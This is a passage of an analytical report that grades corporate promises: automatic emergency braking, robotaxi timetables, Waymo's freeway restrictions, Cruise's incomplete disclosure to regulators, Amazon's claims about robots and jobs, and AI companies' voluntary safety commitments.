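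The industry moved in the direction companies had predicted, but not every company did. GM and Ford both left the robotaxi business, so a city that had planned around either would have needed a new supplier. Anyone relying on a company's timetable should estimate separately when the technology will arrive and whether that company will deliver it.

### The promise that twenty carmakers kept

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash, and brakes if the driver does not. Ten carmakers agreed in September 2015 to make it standard, and ten more joined in March 2016, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA brokered the agreement with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. The 20 carmakers accounted for more than 99 percent of the U.S.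 market.

Under the terms in IIHS (2016), carmakers would fit automatic emergency braking to "virtually all" cars and light trucks of up to 8,500 pounds by September 1, 2022, and to heavier trucks of up to 10,000 pounds by September 1, 2025. To pass a track test, the system had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two runs, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A forward collision warning also had to meet federal requirements on when it alerts the driver.

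The two brokers monitored progress and published annual updates with help from the consumer group Consumer Reports. Each carmaker's commitment letter and yearly figures went into a public federal docket. For the yearly count, "virtually all" meant at least 95 percent of the vehicles a company produced between September and August.

| Production year ending in August | Carmakers that had reached 95 percent |
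|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 |
| 2020 | 10 |
| 2021 | 12 |
| 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 | 20 |

Carmakers progressed at different rates. In the year to August 2018, ten had automatic emergency braking in more than half of their vehicles, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. A year later, Tesla, Volvo, Audi and Mercedes had fulfilled the pledge three years early, NHTSA reported. Five signatories were still below half in 2020, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Ford and Honda fulfilled the pledge in 2021, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Two more automakers cross finish line* (2021).

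The automakers that were behind then caught up quickly, though a year before the deadline there had been reason to expect several to miss the pledge. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Chrysler cars, went from 43 percent to more than 95 percent in a single year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). In the final year, GM rose from 73 to 98 percent, Jaguar Land Rover from 75 to 99, Maserati from 71 to 96 and Porsche from 70 to 96.

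The result has some weaknesses. The carmakers reported their own percentages and could stop reporting once they reached the target. The final table in 2023 repeats an older figure for four of the twenty. Honda reached the target in 2021, fell to 93 percent in 2022 and then rose to 100. The first deadline also allowed companies to leave out cars with manual transmissions, and they had two more years to equip heavier trucks. In 2023 GM had equipped 6 percent of those trucks and Ford 78 percent, according to IIHS. The main promise is still graded "kept" despite these weaknesses.

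Carmakers did keep a fairly modest promise to meet a voluntary standard, which they could do cheaply. In May 2023 NHTSA proposed a tougher rule that would require cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 50 mph and to stop for pedestrians at up to 40 mph, including in the dark. The final rule, which the agency adopted in April 2024, raised the speed for avoiding a vehicle ahead to 62 mph, with compliance due in September 2029. The industry thought it could not meet this standard cheaply, and its main trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

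Even so, the voluntary promise did some good. NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the promise would make the brakes standard three years sooner than regulation could. IIHS had found that such systems cut rear-end crashes by half, and on that basis expected the promise to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025.

### Why the brakes arrived and the robotaxis did not

The braking agreement was easier to keep because it covered a product that carmakers were already selling and set a minimum performance, a percentage and a date. Outsiders also published each company's progress every year. Most robotaxi timetables were for a product that nobody had yet built and used phrases such as "complete autonomy", and no one was responsible for checking them.

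Technical difficulty probably mattered most, because precise promises and public attention did little to help companies that could not yet do what they had promised. Musk's promise of a coast-to-coast drive specified a route, a deadline and that no one would touch the controls, and the press asked about it for years. His January 2025 promise named a city and a month. Tesla kept neither promise. Waymo's promise to add five cities in 2026 had no agreed test or official monitor, yet Waymo had exceeded it by September.

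Monitoring may still explain why the last carmakers finished on time. GM could have fitted the brakes to more of its cars years earlier, so its delay came from cost and priorities, and a yearly public ranking makes that kind of delay embarrassing. But carmakers also tend to add equipment when they redesign a model, and IIHS and Consumer Reports rewarded the brakes in their influential safety ratings. The yearly figures cannot show how much each of these factors contributed.

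The monitors had defined "virtually all" as 95 percent, which prevented a dispute over the phrase in 2023, though the precision did not make the brakes easier to build.

Whether a company already does what it is promising, even on a small scale, is the most informative thing to know about a new timetable. In January 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without drivers in three cities and planned to add two more. When Musk promised in July 2025 that Tesla's robotaxis would reach half the country by December, every one of them in Austin still had an employee in the front seat.

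## Safety limits on driverless vehicles

A driverless-vehicle company can breach a safety limit without choosing to. Managers can decide to keep cars off freeways, but once they let the cars on, staying out of a closed lane depends on the software recognizing the closure. Waymo has a good record on limits that managers control and a much weaker one on limits that depend on the software.

### Waymo's entry to the freeways

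For years Waymo's public service avoided freeways, which made trips much slower. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) describes a 2023 race across Phoenix in which a Tesla took the interstate and covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes, while the Waymo took nearly 55. In January 2024 Waymo said in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) that it would start driverless freeway trips in Phoenix "in a step-by-step manner", with its own employees as the first passengers. It set no date for the public. Waymo also said it made sure it understood both the roads and what its system could do before expanding, as quoted in Popular Science's *Waymo plans to put autonomous taxis on freeways ‘in the coming weeks’*.

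Waymo kept to its stated order for admitting passengers, which is easy to check. It opened freeways to "a growing number of public riders" in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area only in November 2025, according to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). The California Public Utilities Commission had approved its freeway driving in March 2024, as *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* notes, so in California Waymo chose to wait about 20 months, spending part of that time working out procedures with the California Highway Patrol. The wait was expensive enough to make the company's restraint believable.

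The second kind of restraint failed repeatedly in 2026. The April and May entries below come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the later recall documents that give the closed-lane count for the fall.

| Period | What the cars did | Who restricted freeway driving | Condition for returning |
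|---|---|---|---|
| April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times | Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Better awareness of closures and response to them |
| May | Seven cars drove between cones into Bay Area lanes under construction | The same committee, the next day | Root causes identified and "appropriately addressed" |
| October and November | Eleven closed-lane incidents, and an attempt to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), then Waymo in other states | In California, proof of effective correction that satisfies the DMV |

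Waymo acted quickly in May, but it was under public pressure. SFist (2026) reported that a passenger had posted that his car sped through a construction site with police in pursuit, and that he thought he was about to die. The post is dated May 19, the day the committee met. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the committee would have gone as far without the post.

Waymo then recalled 3,871 cars. It began installing new software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had strayed into a zone. On July 29 it reopened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* reported that Waymo described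 its May restriction as voluntary and said the restored service would include "areas with construction".

On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and a video of it spread widely (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Three more closed-lane incidents followed on November 9. On November 11, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". It did not announce the order to the public until November 17, six days later (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"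 warning*, 2026).

By then Waymo had also halted freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had offered freeway trips: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California orders don't apply in the last three, so Waymo chose to stop there. But it would have been hard to defend carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix after a regulator had called the same practice a hazard in Los Angeles. In the spring Waymo had restricted itself after six incidents and again after seven. In the fall it had eight incidents by November 6 and was still driving on freeways three days later, and this time the regulator acted before Waymo did.

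Whether Waymo kept the May limit depends on whether the limit is judged by its wording or its purpose. Waymo's committee had said that restrictions would last until the company found and addressed the root causes. Waymo kept to that wording, since it stayed off freeways until it had a fix it believed in. But judged by its purpose, the limit was broken, because cars were entering closed lanes again about three months after they returned to freeways. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo could reply that the new failures have a different cause. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) paraphrases the company as attributing them to "unusual circumstances". Road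 workers and passengers would find little comfort in that explanation, and judging the limit by its purpose is more useful to them.

In a similar case, federal investigators are examining a software update from late 2025 that was supposed to make Waymo's cars wait for school buses when their red lights are flashing. Claims Journal reported that the cars committed most of their violations after the date by which Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo's record supports believing the company when it says it will stop doing something, but gives much less reason to believe it when it says it has solved the problem and can start again.

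It therefore matters who decides when the condition for returning has been met. In May, Waymo set the condition and judged whether it had met it. The DMV now decides in California, but Waymo still decides when to end its own pause in Arizona, Florida and Texas. In November the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed-lane problem, and at the end of the month its only remedy was still to keep them off freeways.

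### What Cruise left out

Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi unit, made bolder claims than Waymo about its safety. In spring 2023, after a million driverless miles, it said its cars had been in 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers would have in similar conditions. That summer it ran full-page newspaper advertisements telling readers that humans are terrible drivers. In August one of its cars collided with a fire truck in San Francisco, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

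Cruise also presented itself as open with the authorities, a promise that is easy to keep until a company has something embarrassing to report. Some of that openness was compulsory, since NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the crash as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

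Cruise told reporters about the other driver and its own car's hard braking, but not about the dragging. The next day its staff showed DMV officials a video at a meeting. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the car's second movement from another government agency. The DMV got the full footage on October 13. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video at the meeting.

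The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had intended to play the full video to officials, but a poor internet connection interfered in some meetings. Staff never mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The firm did not find that staff had intended to deceive the regulators in those meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

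The grade for openness is "broken" whether or not Cruise meant to mislead officials, because a promise of openness does not depend on motive. An official who left a meeting without knowing that the car had dragged someone had not been told the most important fact. Cruise's written reports are worse than the meetings, because a bad internet connection cannot explain what they left out. Its early crash reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

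The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, saying that the cars endangered the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city. Waymo likewise extended a stop to the rest of the country in 2026 after one state's regulator acted. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash, and its chief executive resigned.

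The known fines totaled about $2.1 million: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. That was small next to the more than $10 billion GM had by then spent on Cruise. Losing the permits and the public's trust did far more damage than the fines, but the cover-up alone does not explain why the business ended. Cruise went back to testing with human drivers in 2024. When GM stopped funding the robotaxi work that December, it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The collision probably made that decision easier by setting Cruise back a year while Waymo kept growing.

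### The observer in Aurora's cab

Aurora had said it would not launch driverless trucks until it had completed its safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the truck is acceptably safe on a particular route. In late 2024 it postponed the launch to April 2025 to finish the safety case. It then began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat, though an observer rode in the back on some trips.

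Less than three weeks later, Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat. It announced the change itself and explained that Paccar, which builds the trucks, had asked for it because the base vehicle contained some prototype parts. Aurora said that the observer would not operate the truck and that its own testing showed no need for one.

By its own account, Aurora met the literal condition by completing the safety case before it launched. But Aurora wrote the case and decided when it was complete, so outsiders are mostly taking its word. The launch kept Aurora's promise in the sense that the software drives the route alone, since the observer in the cab does not drive, but it did not give freight companies the savings they might have hoped for from removing the person in the cab.

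The observer in Aurora's trucks was there at the request of Paccar, which makes the trucks. Texas did not require a permit for driverless trucks at the time, and no regulator is known to have asked for the observer. Paccar's name is on the truck, so it would share the blame for a crash, yet it would earn little from driverless freight. Aurora needed Paccar's trucks and had reason to comply. A supplier can therefore enforce a limit that the operator thinks unnecessary, and can do so faster than a regulator, but only as long as the operator needs that supplier. By late 2025 Aurora was planning to run trucks from another maker, International, without an observer in 2026.

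Aurora deserves credit for promptly disclosing the change, including the awkward fact that its own partner had requested it. But anyone who had read only the launch announcement would still have believed that the front seats were empty.

### What a good crash record leaves open

Waymo usually answers questions about safety by citing its crash record. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. It also puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent, according to Rivers.

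The method is sensible. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and divides by the miles its cars drove without a human at the wheel. For the human rate, it uses police-reported crashes and estimates of total traffic in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It also adds an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report to the police. That estimate could be wrong, and Waymo is evaluating its own cars. Still, plausible errors in the estimate are too small to explain a gap of 82 percent. The gap is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

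The injury-crash count does not show whether the cars stay out of closed lanes. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not be included in the count. The fall incidents also happened after the analysis ended.

An overall average can hide a problem on one type of road as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of a company's miles are on freeways and that human drivers have the same injury-crash rate on every road. If the company's cars crash 50 percent more often than humans on freeways but about 85 percent less often elsewhere, their overall rate relative to humans is

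0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 0.153 ≈ 0.18

Waymo could truthfully advertise 82 percent fewer injury crashes even if its freeway service were more dangerous than a human driver. Nothing suggests that it is, but that figure alone cannot rule it out.

Cruise's 54 percent figure had the same gap. Even if it was right, no one could have used it to predict what the car would do with a person underneath it, or what the company would tell the DMV the next morning.

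Eleven closed-lane incidents do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous overall than human drivers, and a city that banned the cars from its streets because of them might end up with more injuries. California's order avoids this mistake by covering only freeways.

To judge whether Waymo observes this limit, a regulator would need to know how many closures its cars encountered as well as how many they entered. Eleven incidents in 40 days could mean that the software fails at one closure in ten or one in ten thousand.

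## Warehouse robots and promises about jobs

Amazon says it has added more than a million jobs since it began buying warehouse robots in 2012. In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal plans to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033. Both figures can be accurate, because the first is measured against Amazon's past workforce and the second against the larger workforce it would need without more robots. Companies seldom say which comparison they are making when they talk about robots and jobs, which makes many of their statements impossible to check.

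### What Amazon has said since 2012

Amazon made no promises about jobs when it agreed to buy the robot maker Kiva for about $775 million. In its announcement, Amazon (2012) called Kiva's technology "another way to improve productivity". The robots carry shelves to workers, who previously walked miles to fetch products.

Amazon's claims about jobs came later. On an undated page from when it had 100,000 of these robots, Amazon said it had added about 300,000 full-time jobs since 2012, "disproving the misconception that machines are replacing humans". Ten years after buying Kiva, it reported more than 520,000 robots and over a million added jobs. When it deployed its millionth robot in mid-2025, Amazon wrote that the machines "work alongside our employees" and that its newest warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, needed 30 percent more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering. *Amazon’s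 HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Amazon's leaders still say people will always be crucial.

These figures show that Amazon grew while it automated, but not that robots caused the growth, since a retailer whose sales rise that fast needs more people with or without robots. The figures also do not commit Amazon to employing any particular number of people in future.

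Amazon's most specific forecast came from Scott Anderson, its director of robotics fulfillment. On a press tour of a Baltimore warehouse on April 30, 2019, he said technology was at least ten years away from fully automating a single order (Bose, 2019, *Amazon dismisses idea automation will eliminate all its warehouse jobs soon*). This forecast is easier to disprove than the same forecast about a whole warehouse, because it would be wrong if even one order were processed without human handling before the end of April 2029.

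Anderson's forecast has more than two years left, and it looks less likely to hold than it did. One obstacle in 2019 was picking a product out of a bin without damaging the others. Amazon now has a robot, Vulcan, that picks items from storage shelves with a camera and a suction cup. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of Amazon's October earnings call, reports that the company also doubled its fleet of robotic arms in 2026. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes another leaked plan, which covers the buildings where packages are loaded into vehicles. Carrying out that plan would not by itself disprove the forecast, because workers could still have picked the items earlier.

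### The internal plans

In *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, apicciano quotes at length from a Times story based on interviews and internal strategy documents. Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid more than 160,000 U.S. hires by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. In 2024 executives told the board they hoped to continue to avoid adding to the U.S. workforce, even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. Amazon would then avoid hiring more than 600,000 people. The robotics team's "ultimate goal" was to automate 75 percent of operations.

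Robots already assist with about 75 percent of Amazon's deliveries, according to the aggregator Particle News. This figure is easy to confuse with the 75 percent goal, but a robot can assist with a delivery that several people also handle.

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, reflected one group's viewpoint and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. That is a good reason to be cautious about the exact numbers. But the group develops most of Amazon's robots, and executives had taken the central idea to the board, so it was more than a passing proposal. Udit Madan, Amazon's head of worldwide operations, told the Times that the company has long used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, for example in rural delivery depots.

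The documents also discussed avoiding the words "automation" and "A.I." in favor of "advanced technology", and replacing "robot" with "cobot", which implies collaboration. In *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation*, Fox and Shorey (2025) criticize such language for presenting replacement as collaboration. Amazon said it was not insisting that executives avoid any terms, and its website supports that. On October 22, the company published *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), which praised its recent "AI and automation breakthroughs". The same page says the new systems "work alongside" employees, so Amazon was still using the language of collaboration as well as the terms "AI" and "automation".

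### How both claims can be true

Let B be the number of employees at the start of a period and A the number at the end. Let C be the number the company would have needed at the end without the additional robots. Then

jobs added = A − B

hires avoided = C − A

A company can add jobs and avoid hires at the same time if its future workforce is larger than today's but smaller than it would have been without more robots. Amazon had almost 1.2 million U.S. employees in 2025. If it has 1.3 million in 2033 but would have needed 1.9 million without more robots, it will have added about 100,000 jobs and avoided 600,000 hires.

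Under the plan described to the board, Amazon would avoid 600,000 hires. If it added nobody, its U.S. workforce would stay at about 1.2 million instead of growing to about 1.8 million, and it would create no net U.S. jobs. Amazon could still say that it creates jobs if it counted only the new technicians, included other countries or started from an earlier year. Its U.S. workforce has more than tripled since 2018, so it had fewer than 400,000 U.S. employees then. If the total fell to a million by 2033, Amazon would have almost 200,000 fewer U.S. jobs than in 2025 but could truthfully claim to have created more than 600,000 since 2018.

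The weak point in the avoided-hiring figure is C, which nobody can observe. The figure assumes that Amazon would sell just as much without the robots. If Madan is right that automation helps the business expand, Amazon would not make some of those sales without them. Suppose that without more robots Amazon's sales grew by 60 percent instead of doubling, and that its staffing needs grew in proportion to sales. If doubling sales would require 600,000 extra workers, 60 percent growth would require 360,000, and the number of hires avoided would fall to that level.

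Critics can overstate their case too. Most of the jobs in Amazon's plan do not exist yet, but the headline of Nusca (2025), *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*, suggests that half a million people would lose their jobs.

The same arithmetic applies to Amazon's Shreveport warehouse, which has about 2,000 employees. According to the documents, automation let Amazon employ a quarter fewer people there in 2024 than it otherwise would have. At that ratio, the warehouse would have needed about 2,670 workers without automation, so Amazon avoided about 670 hires. More than 160 of the employees are robotics technicians. If Amazon's claim of 30 percent more technical staff refers to roughly that group, automation added about 37 of those jobs. Amazon could truthfully advertise the 37 technical jobs, or the 2,000 jobs that came with the new building, without mentioning the 670 hires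 it avoided.

### Layoffs, attrition and avoided hiring

A layoff ends a current employee's job. Attrition shrinks a workforce when people leave and the company does not replace them. Avoided hiring means the company never opens a position it would otherwise have needed.

Layoffs are the easiest of the three to see. In October 2025 Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. Richter (2025) calculated in *Even as Revenues Grow, Amazon to Lay off 14,000. Why?* that this was roughly 4 percent of its office staff. Chief executive Andy Jassy said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven" and blamed the company's culture, according to Chain Drug Review. Outsiders can doubt that explanation, but they know the cuts happened and roughly how large they were.

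Job losses through attrition are harder to see than layoffs. Amazon's warehouse in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, had about 4,000 workers when the Times reported on it. An internal analysis projected that after new robots arrived, the warehouse would handle 10 percent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people, or up to 57 percent more items per worker. Amazon planned no layoffs there and expected to shrink the workforce as people left. If 3 percent of workers left each month, a modest rate assumed here for illustration, and Amazon replaced none of them, the site would lose 1,200 people in about a year. A company whose workers leave that often can easily keep a promise of no layoffs, but the promise would not protect the number of jobs in the town.

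When a company uses robots to avoid hiring, it leaves almost no public record. The Times interviewed a 28-year-old man near Stone Mountain who had passed Amazon's initial screening and was checking its hiring site with a tool that refreshed the page every ten seconds. He had not seen a job there for five months. No one outside Amazon could tell whether robots were the reason.

Each kind of claim needs its own measure:

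| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Robots do not cause layoffs | Dismissals at each site before and after the robots arrive |
| Robots do not shrink the workforce | Paid hours at the same sites, including temporary workers |
| The company creates jobs | Change in employee numbers from a stated date, in a stated country |
| Automation avoids hiring | Paid hours per item, compared with similar sites that have fewer robots |

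Companywide figures are a poor substitute for the last measure. Particle News reports that packages shipped per Amazon employee rose from 175 in 2015 to 3,870 in 2024. Much of this 22-fold increase probably came from Amazon taking over deliveries that outside carriers used to make, since robots alone cannot plausibly explain it.

Amazon says robots make warehouse work safer, and site-level injury data let researchers test that claim. A study in the journal *ILR Review* found 40 percent fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its traditional ones, but 77 percent more minor injuries linked to repetitive movement, according to IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). The claim therefore holds for severe injuries but not for these minor ones. No comparable data exist on how much hiring companies avoid by using robots.

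### The count in late 2026

Amazon had 1.556 million employees worldwide at the end of 2024 and 1.576 million a year later, an increase of 1.3 percent, according to Diongson in *Amazon's global workforce reached 1.576 million employees by end of 2025*. In October 2026 Amazon's finance chief said the company was using more than a million robots. Koetsier guesses "maybe even 1.5 million".

Stenlund (2026) reports in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* that hundreds of robots move goods and sort packages at a site in Tracy, California, and that they have changed the work without making the staff redundant. More of the jobs there involve monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting.

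Slow growth in headcount is also what the internal plan predicted. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that North American sales were up 6 percent from a year earlier, and it said on the earnings call that its fulfillment cost per item had fallen for a fourth year. These figures are consistent with the plan but don't confirm it, because the employee count is worldwide and includes office staff, while the plan concerns hiring in the United States.

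Amazon's seasonal hiring is even less informative. When the Times asked about the documents, Amazon pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holidays but would not say how many of the jobs were permanent. In 2026 the number rose to 300,000 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). A company replacing permanent workers with robots and temporary staff could report the same increase. The documents projected that Stone Mountain would rely more on temporary workers after its conversion.

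### Foxconn's million robots

In July 2011 the chairman of Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles iPhones, told employees at a company dance that the company would phase in a million robots over three years, according to Rock (2011). China's state news agency reported that Foxconn, which had 10,000 robots at the time, planned to have 300,000 in 2012 and a million by 2014, according to Coroblog's *The truth about Foxconn’s Foxbot industrial robots*.

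There was good reason to doubt Foxconn's plan from the start, because it called for as many industrial robots in three years as were then working worldwide. Coroblog notes that manufacturers had built only about two million in half a century, and that roughly half were still in operation. Foxconn produced and installed perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 in 2012, at most a tenth of that year's target, according to an estimate in Tobe (2013), *Foxconn Foxbot Update*.

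Foxconn had 40,000 robots by October 2016, or 4 percent of its goal of one million, according to Next Big Future's *Foxconn reaches 40,000 robots of original 1 million robot automation goal* (2016). The grade is "broken". In November 2011, The Christian Science Monitor's *Huge employer in China makes big step toward robots* reported a more lenient version of the plan, which gave Foxconn three to five years to replace 500,000 workers. The grade would be the same if Foxconn also had five years to reach one million robots.

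Foxconn's robots arrived far later than Gou said they would. Amazon's internal forecasts deserve some doubt too. Its robotics team may have been more candid in a leaked plan than the company would be in a press release, but the team still had a reason to promise the board large savings, and it could be wrong about what its machines would do. In October 2025, Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. By late February 2026, the company had stopped using Blue Jay in operations. To its credit, Amazon added that news to the top of the original announcement.

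### Walmart's flat headcount

In September 2025 Walmart said publicly much of what Amazon's executives had told their board in private. *Why Walmart's U.S. CEO says staffing levels will remain steady* (Wahba, 2025) reports that John Furner, the U.S. chief executive, thought the company would have roughly the same number of people in two, three and five years. Walmart then had about 1.6 million U.S. employees. In a statement later that month, quoted by Fortune (2025), the company said it expected headcount "to remain flat as roles evolve" over the next three years. Its chief people officer, Donna Morris, applied this forecast to Walmart's worldwide workforce of 2.1 million, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart CEO Foresees AI Transforming 'Literally Every Job'*.

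Even with a flat headcount, Walmart could employ fewer people than it otherwise would have, because it expects its revenue to keep rising. If it sold 4 percent more goods each year for three years and would otherwise have added staff in proportion, staying at 2.1 million workers would mean about 262,000 fewer jobs.

Walmart's statements are forecasts, since the company said "expect" and Furner said "I think". Graders can still check them if they decide now what "flat" means. A tolerance of 3 percent seems fair and would allow the worldwide total to rise or fall by 63,000 by September 2028. Furner's remark needs to be graded separately because it covers only the United States and runs to 2030. Neither grade would reflect a cut in hours, since part-time and full-time workers count the same.

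### Which promises can be graded

| Statement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Foxconn: a million robots by 2014 | Broken |
| Amazon: at least ten years until one order is fully automated | Open until April 2029 |
| Walmart: flat headcount for three years | Open until September 2028 |
| Amazon: robots work alongside people | Too vague; true of any site with one worker left |
| Amazon: automation creates jobs | Too vague; no starting date, place or number |
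| Amazon: people will always be crucial | Too vague; ten technicians could be crucial |

The table omits Amazon's internal targets because the company never publicly committed to them. The vague statements should carry almost no weight with anyone deciding whether to take a warehouse job or base a town's budget on a warehouse. A union contract that restricts automation gives workers a firmer commitment. Amazon has said only that the final headcount at Stone Mountain is subject to change. A county official there could plan around a specific promise if Amazon made one, such as keeping at least 3,500 permanent employees through 2029.

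## AI companies' promises on testing, disclosure and safety resources

Amazon's public assurances about jobs were mostly too vague to grade. AI companies have made more specific promises about safety, often in writing and to governments that asked for them. Sixteen companies signed a set of commitments for the White House in 2023 and 2024. Sixteen signed another set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and nine companies signed both. All the promises are voluntary, and only one had a deadline.

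### What the companies signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promised to:

- test new models for dangerous abilities and social harms, partly with outside experts (red-teaming)
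- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of the model
- reward outsiders who find flaws
- help people recognize AI-generated audio and images
- publish a report on every significant new model, including its safety tests and limitations
- prioritize research on bias, privacy and other risks to society
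- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies chose to take on these eight commitments "immediately", according to the July fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). None has a deadline, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

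The two groups' commitments covered different models. The July wording covered models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 as one example. If that frontier moves as the industry advances, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to produce a report. The September wording closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signing company's own best existing model.

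In Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. A safety framework is a company's published rules for which safeguards a model needs, given its capabilities. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to state in its framework at what point a risk would become intolerable, how it would stay below that point, and what it would do if a model reached it. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

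The text also allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and to withhold details that they themselves judge would reveal too much sensitive commercial information.

### The promise with a deadline

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of what the signatories have published. Sorted by company, the entries for the original sixteen in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* look like this:

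| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
| A document of another kind | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document meets the Seoul commitments. xAI had only a draft at the deadline.

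The core of the Seoul promise is to publish a document, but the document must also include specific components. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found nine days after the summit opened that ten of the sixteen companies had missed at least one component. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarizes the group's tracker as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short, which this report classes as kept, partly kept and broken promises. Meta and xAI are among the four because the Midas Project judged what they published incomplete.

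The result looks even weaker without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had all published frameworks before the Seoul summit began. Of the other thirteen signatories, seven produced one by the deadline.

Some of the companies that missed the deadline had sounded confident. Reid Hoffman, Inflection's co-founder, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), "We look forward to discussing our safety framework alongside other companies". Inflection did not publish a framework. It could argue that the commitments cover only frontier models, which it no longer built, but Microsoft had already hired most of its staff two months before it signed.

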